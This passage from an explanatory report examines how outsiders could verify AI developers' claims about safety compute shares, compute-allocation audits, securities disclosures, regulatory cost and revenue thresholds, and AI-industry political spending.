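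One week is also a small sample, because a large training run or a round of tests before a release could change the share a lot. An average over several weeks that an outsider picked at random after the quarter ended would be much better evidence. Even if the reported share is accurate, a low one is weak evidence of neglect. Anthropic cautions, according to Infobae, that safety research may need less computing power than training a leading model.

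Anthropic says that outside evaluators will monitor these measures, and METR's staff already have access similar to an employee's. They could classify a random sample of projects without seeing the company's labels, then publish how often theirs differed. This would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, although honest reviewers can more easily disagree about a project's purpose than about how much soot a chimney emits.

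### OpenAI's percentages

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. As worded, the promise was for a fixed amount, though many people remember it as a fifth of OpenAI's compute. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by then and used 1,000 over the four years, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total.

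The team lasted less than a year. Its leader, Jan Leike, resigned in 2024, complaining that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing resources, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal website. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI published no accounts for the pledge, so the evidence that it broke the pledge comes from insiders.

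An OpenAI safety document updated in May 2026 still included a 20% compute commitment, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026). ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, found no description in the document of how OpenAI measures or reports the commitment.

Another 20% figure, with a different meaning, appeared in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its computing this way, its total compute use would rise by 2%.

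OpenAI's figure from September 2026, between 5% and 10% shifted to safety work, measures a change in the share that safety work receives. A developer that raises this share from 2% to 9% and one that raises it from 20% to 27% have both shifted seven percentage points. To check such a claim, an auditor needs the share before and after the shift, measured with the same definition of safety work.

Disputes over categories also arise outside safety. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that in February, ten current and former OpenAI employees described resources moving away from experimental research and towards the language models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment". Both accounts could be true if Chen counts most research on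 language models as foundational.

According to the same article, OpenAI's researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and records of those applications could help to settle such arguments. Researchers write the applications to get chips rather than to impress a regulator, so an auditor could learn a lot from the stated purpose of each project. The refusals would also show which work the company chose not to support.

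### Dean and Larsen's proposal

Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit how much compute companies may use to make models more capable. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* might require companies to use all their compute to run existing models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, but if one became necessary, they would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. A limit would require a developer that now publishes its compute allocation voluntarily to prove that it had complied, and would give it much more reason to distort the figures.

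Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could produce a report that somebody else can check:

1. **Log every workload.** The company keeps a database that accounts for all its compute in chip-hours. An entry for a research job gives its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data, and links to any other jobs it started. An entry for customer use gives the customer's account and the model, and notes whether the company later trained on the results.
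2. **Classify the workloads.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers then sort the work into "capabilities" and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. **Publish the shares.** A report might come out every two weeks, with the method, the conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.
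4. **Describe a random sample of projects.** The report describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category.
5. **Have an outside auditor verify the report.**

The conversion rates matter because chips differ so much in speed. If safety researchers use 100 hours on an old chip while their colleagues use 100 hours on one four times as fast, safety gets half the hours but only a fifth of the compute.

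Dean and Larsen give an example of a finished allocation:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |

The 2% that feeds into training brings the capabilities total to 66%. From this table, a press officer could still report safety's share as 4% of all compute, 8% with the misuse classifiers included, or about 6% of research (4 ÷ 68). But readers would have all the lines and could work out which share the company had used.

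The company would draw the 30 projects in proportion to their compute, so a large mislabelled project would probably appear. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute in the category, 30 draws would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If they used 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. These odds assume that the reader can recognise a wrong label from the description, which the company writes, so the auditor should also read the code and data behind some of the 30. The sample can't reveal a workload missing from the log, so the auditor also has to compare the log's total with outside records of the developer's chips.

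Classifying activities remains the hardest step. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it because they want the public to keep access to the models and because it would leave companies no room for extra safety research. They would still rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI, but they would not spend much effort on activities that use little compute. They also suggest dropping their exemption for narrow safety research if it proves too hard to judge.

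That caution suits a limit on capabilities research, but the resulting figure is a poor measure of a company's safety effort because it excludes, by design, a lot of work that helps with safety. A regulator interested in both would need to publish two figures.

Serving customers is probably the easiest category to verify, since customers have their own bills and usage records. Outsiders can also roughly check the split between research and running models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how that research group estimates both for five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Such estimates could expose a wildly wrong split, but they don't show how much of the research concerned safety.

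Dean and Larsen judge their own basic version "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under so much pressure to get round it. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the method would be accurate enough for its main purpose, because the error could not hide whether capabilities research had fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example of a slowdown. But the method could easily fail to verify a claim that safety research had risen from 4% to 8%, because that change is smaller than the error.

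They also want companies to publish the figures through a channel where false reports carry penalties. A company could start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move to its financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive and board who could be liable for the figures to want their own staff to check them first.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. US securities law requires listed companies to publish annual accounts audited by an independent firm, and quarterly accounts that the auditor normally only reviews. Anyone who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that it lied on purpose. For most later statements, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether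 it was true.

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of 2 November disclosed quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it would be a poor measure of Anthropic's spending. The company also reported about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

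Outsiders can test some of these totals. A developer's commitment to buy computing power is a future sale for its supplier, and listed suppliers must report the value of the work they have contracted to do. They usually give one figure for all customers, so the comparison is crude, but a developer that exaggerated its commitments would risk contradicting its supplier's accounts.

A company's accounts don't show how much it spends on safety. US accounting rules require a total for research and development, but they don't define AI safety or require a separate line for it. If a developer puts a safety percentage in the text of its annual report, the auditor's opinion on the accounts doesn't cover it. Investors could still sue if the percentage was false, but they would have to show that it mattered to them as investors, and the company could answer that it had used a reasonable definition of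 safety.

It would also be harder to sue a company for saying "we will devote 20% of our compute to safety" than for saying "we devoted 20% last year", because the law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings. That protection doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering. Securities regulators could help most by requiring any company that publishes a safety share to publish the definition and calculation with it, and to keep both the same from year to year.

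### Legal tests based on cost or revenue

Lawmakers also use money to decide which developers to regulate. SB 53 uses a $500 million revenue test that includes affiliates' revenue. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Revenue is much easier to verify. A company has one revenue figure for the year, an auditor has often examined it, and customers and the tax authority hold matching records. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in a single quarter, which is clearly above California's threshold.

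Training cost must be calculated for each model, and it depends on the price of a chip-hour. The developer with 35,000 chips running for 90 days used 75.6 million chip-hours. If it owned the chips and each cost $1.20 an hour to run and replace, the training cost about $91 million. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it cost about $151 million. The same run could therefore fall on either side of a $100 million threshold. SB 1047 dealt with this by using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, which a regulator can look up.

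A fixed price doesn't settle what to include. Casper and colleagues argue that some exclusions recommended by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could become loopholes. Developers also have to divide spending on salaries and data among models.

But a revenue test is a poor way to decide which models need scrutiny, because revenue is only weakly related to how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train one of the most capable models in the world and have no revenue at all. Revenue works well for deciding which companies can afford more paperwork, and SB 53 sensibly uses it only for its extra duties.

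### Political spending by AI companies

AI companies and their backers also appear in the reports that election regulators receive. They gave large sums ahead of the 2026 US elections, partly to influence who would write the rules on AI. By early 2026 the main known amounts were:

| Source of the money | Recipient | Amount | Main public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future | $125 million | Federal reports |
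| Greg Brockman and his wife | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Federal reports |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic's own announcement |
| Meta | Committees active in state elections | $65 million | State reports |

Andreessen Horowitz is an investment firm, and Brockman is OpenAI's president. Leading the Future, which opposes state-level AI regulation, announced its own total, and the New York Times reported Meta's. Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the campaign, so the final totals will be higher.

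Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. are super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums but must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Companies with federal contracts may not give to super PACs, though executives of those companies may give their own money. An auditor could therefore go beyond the staff's formal check by comparing corporate donors with the government's public database of contracts.

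To look for missing spending, the auditor could start with television stations, which must publish details of the political advertising they sell. The auditor could then add up one committee's purchases across stations and compare the total with the committee's report, which would be a proper test of whether the report is complete. The FEC can't open such an audit without a quorum, but journalists and rival campaigns can make the same comparison themselves.

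Public First Action is a non-profit, and such groups generally don't have to name their donors. If such a group passes money to a super PAC, the super PAC can truthfully report the group as the donor, and readers of that report may never learn which company supplied the money. Outsiders know about Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic chose to announce it. Finland's 2025 rule on passed-on contributions closed a similar gap for candidates.

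Anthropic's listing does not solve this problem either, because US securities rules do not require a company to itemise its political spending. A $20 million gift is also too small to notice in the accounts of a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue. Meta's spending in state elections is outside the FEC's remit, so anyone who wants a national total has to collect reports from each state and avoid counting transfers between committees twice.
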